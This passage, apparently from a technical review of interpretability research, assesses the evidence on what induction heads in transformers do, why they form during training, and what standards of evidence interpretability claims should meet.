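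Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is to compare the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, as Olsson and colleagues did. If the later token is much easier to predict, the model is making good use of the earlier text. The other measure is few-shot accuracy. A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then give "big", which the model should pair with "small". Literal copying can't solve this, because "small" doesn't appear in the prompt.

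On the first measure, the case for dependence is strong in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of earlier text came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, and described the evidence there as correlational. A later study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Zero ablation can do damage of its own, but this control makes that an unlikely explanation for such a large difference.

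The result for few-shot accuracy is quite different. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. To find these, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into a prompt whose answers had been shuffled, so that its examples taught nothing useful:

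function-vector score = *P*(right answer, average inserted) − *P*(right answer, shuffled prompt alone)

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. At first, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. But heads with high induction scores tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, and vice versa, so the induction ablations also removed heads that carried the task. When they spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely.

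The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks are likely to matter for another. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for choosing and testing, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Still, the bias can't explain why removing pure induction heads had so little effect.

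The ranking also reversed under Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the difference between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore arises because they use the same name for two different abilities.

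The dependence claim gets a high grade when applied to predicting repeated text in small models, a moderate one for the same ability in larger models, and a low one for few-shot learning in models above a billion weights. The role claim gets similar grades because there is good evidence that these heads find an earlier match and copy what followed, but much less evidence that larger models work out a new task from examples this way.

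The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* supports the standard account of induction heads with ablations in attention-only models, the heads' reliance on previous-token heads, and the sudden appearance of induction heads as in-context learning improves. This evidence is relevant to what the heads do but doesn't settle why they form.

### Why induction heads form

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (2015) that a research question can rule out the correct answer. If biologists ask what a trait is for, every acceptable answer names a function, and "it's a by-product" sounds like giving up. If they ask what explains the trait's form and distribution, "it's a by-product" is an acceptable answer that needs evidence like any other. Lloyd's main example is the female orgasm. Researchers kept proposing ways it might help women reproduce,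 often on poor evidence. They gave less attention to the idea that women have it because men do and the sexes share early development, which is also why men have nipples.

The question "What are induction heads for?" has an obvious answer, in-context learning, and it is hard to think of another. Asking why these heads form when they do draws attention to the amount of repetition in the training text, the number of layers and whatever else the model is learning at that moment.

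In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the margin by which the models predicted the 500th token better than the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The probability they typically gave the right token was at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th before the change, and about 1.5 times as high after it. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the improvement.

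Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads and better in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. For example, the model might be learning at that point to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so the two changes could have been further apart than they seemed.

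To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. A standard model needs a previous-token head because a key describes only its own position until an earlier layer adds to it. The new design, called a smeared key, mixed each key with the one before:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own *s* between 0 and 1. When *s* is small, the key at "Dursley" is mostly the key for "Mrs", so a single head can perform induction. The large improvement in in-context learning now appeared in one-layer models, and it came earlier in training in deeper ones.

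This is good evidence that an operation like induction produces the improvement, and against the idea that the improvement needs some broader ability to combine layers. It is weaker evidence about large models, which may have other mechanisms. It also doesn't test an origin claim, because the smeared key made induction easier to learn, and an origin claim predicts what happens when induction stops being useful.

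In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in the formation of induction heads. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of two labeled handwritten characters followed by another character of the same kind as one of them. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to look back to find the right one. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy, and then improved suddenly as induction heads formed.

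The researchers then used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they overwrote selected activations with the values a finished circuit would produce, so the rest of the network learned as if that part already worked. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token made little difference to the sudden improvement. Supplying everything the first layer contributes shortened the improvement from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When only the matching step or only the copying step remained to be learned, the network learned it smoothly.

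A product of three numbers shows why a combination of gradual steps can look sudden. Suppose the circuit works only as well as *a* × *b* × *c*, and the loss is

*L* = ½(1 − *abc*)²

The slope for *a* is −*bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three start at 0.1, the slope is about −0.01, so *a* hardly changes. Clamping *b* and *c* at 1 while *a* is still 0.1 makes the slope −0.9, so *a* changes 90 times as fast. Each part improves slowly until the others work, and then all of them improve quickly.

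Singh and colleagues could also tell which part caused a delay. More kinds of character slowed the matching step, while more labels slowed the copying step. In this small network, we can be nearly certain that the heads formed because they helped the model use its examples, since the task offered no other way to get beyond 50 percent. We can't be as certain about language models, because ordinary text offers many other ways to lower the loss.

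The same experiments show why a particular induction head is hard to explain. The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer was about 98 percent accurate on its own, and the other seven together were about as accurate. Any one of the eight could learn the task, though more slowly, if the researchers switched off the rest from the start of training. Switching off one head at a time in the trained network would have made most of them look useless.

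If induction heads enable few-shot learning, training that produces more of them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. They made the exercises rarer during training and gave every model the same amount of computation. At the two smaller sizes, the exercises led to slightly more induction heads, in earlier layers. Few-shot performance was about the same as with ordinary text.

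At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks such as choosing or transforming words. Sabry and Belz conclude that encouraging a mechanism doesn't make a model depend on it. But at that size the ordinary model also had the strongest induction heads, so the exercises hadn't clearly encouraged the mechanism. The exercises also displaced ordinary text, and every model trained with them predicted ordinary text less well. The smaller models provide better evidence that more induction doesn't automatically mean more few-shot learning.

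The most direct test is to remove the reward for copying. Sahin and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) by leaving out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted correctly, almost a third of all tokens. The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads, as expected if they form because copying lowers the loss. The model got better at predicting the tokens that copying couldn't, so it hadn't simply learned less from training on fewer tokens, which might also have weakened the heads. On few-shot tasks whose answers didn't appear in the prompt, it did about as well as a normal model.

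In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Luo and Pan and by Wang and Murfet, described earlier, changing the training data sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads, which is consistent with the first half of this result.

The grade for the origin claim therefore depends on its wording. There is fairly good evidence that induction heads form because copying helps to predict repeated text, although the heads only weakened when Sahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying. The claim that they form because they enable few-shot learning gets a low grade, because gradient descent can't build a head for a later benefit and a model can learn to generalise from examples with much less copying than usual.

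### What happens to them later

In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first been strong induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

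Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone that some heads abandon during training once a more effective method develops. Or these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided. The second explanation doesn't easily account for function-vector heads that show little induction, since removing those also seriously harms performance. But some of them never had high induction scores, so the first explanation doesn't cover every head either. Sahin and colleagues' result counts against a strict version of the first explanation, in which a model must develop ordinary induction before it can learn tasks from examples. A weaker version, in which induction merely helps, remains possible.

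According to Biderman and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorised tasks in their weights. Yin and Steinhardt themselves attribute the change to function-vector heads taking over learning from the prompt. Under the first explanation, a model might ignore unfamiliar examples, while under the second, a model with good function-vector heads should still be able to use them.

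The claim that training kept induction heads because they perform induction is wrong for the heads that later changed function. It is plausible for the many that remained induction heads to the end. The loss on late tokens still depends on those heads, but that doesn't show why training kept them. The claim remains ungraded for them until someone runs the maintenance test from the table, which would stop rewarding copying after the heads have formed.

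### How much evidence to demand

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model to justify an origin claim, and many don't need one. The evidence for a claim should match what the claim will be used for. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and give each standard a purpose. Falsifiable claims help to repair a known fault, reproducible ones to detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and predictive ones to anticipate failures. None of these purposes requires an origin claim.

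Repairing a model still requires more evidence than one successful ablation. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates for these people and leads to masculine words could be responding to the profession or to the sex, and both labels pass every test on that text. The neuron is evidence of bias only if it responds to the profession, and editing it could break correct translations if it responds to the sex. They also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A developer who wants to change refusals needs to know about that limit, but doesn't need to know when the feature formed during training.

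Potts (2025) makes the pragmatic case most clearly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that the field should favour methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. One of Potts's examples is that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which process text without standard attention. To make that improvement, designers needed to know that copying from context was useful and that their models were bad at it, but not why transformers had learned to do it. But Potts also thinks that AI urgently needs scientific theories, so this is a preference about where to start rather than a case against explanation.

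Biderman and colleagues set a higher standard because they want three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting what a training run will produce, correcting the run while it is under way, and designing training to give a chosen result. They count induction heads as a success story because researchers have followed the link with in-context learning through training and across many settings. That is fair for the link itself, but Yin and Steinhardt show that the link weakens or disappears depending on the measure and the size of the model.

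Prediction doesn't always require history. Biderman and colleagues concede that one could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding its cause. If ten models from the same recipe have all developed induction heads, the eleventh probably will too. History becomes necessary when the recipe changes. Suppose a developer plans to remove most repeated passages from the training text. Induction heads should come later or be weaker if they form because of repetition, but the change should matter much less if they form because the model needs them to learn from examples. The developer can't tell from past runs which forecast is right.

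A mistake about origin can also waste a training run. Someone who believed that induction heads exist because they enable few-shot learning might well add copying exercises to the training data, as Sabry and Belz did in an experiment, and get a model that is worse at predicting ordinary text and no better at learning from examples.

A reviewer can reasonably accept a repair that rests on a dependence claim, or a design idea that rests on a role claim, without asking for retraining, but should ask for it when a paper claims that a component exists because of what it does or predicts what a different training recipe will produce. If retraining the large model is too expensive, the authors can run the test on small models and check how far the result holds as size increases. If even that isn't possible, they can still publish the ablation, present their explanation of the component's origin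 as a hypothesis, and state what result would refute it.
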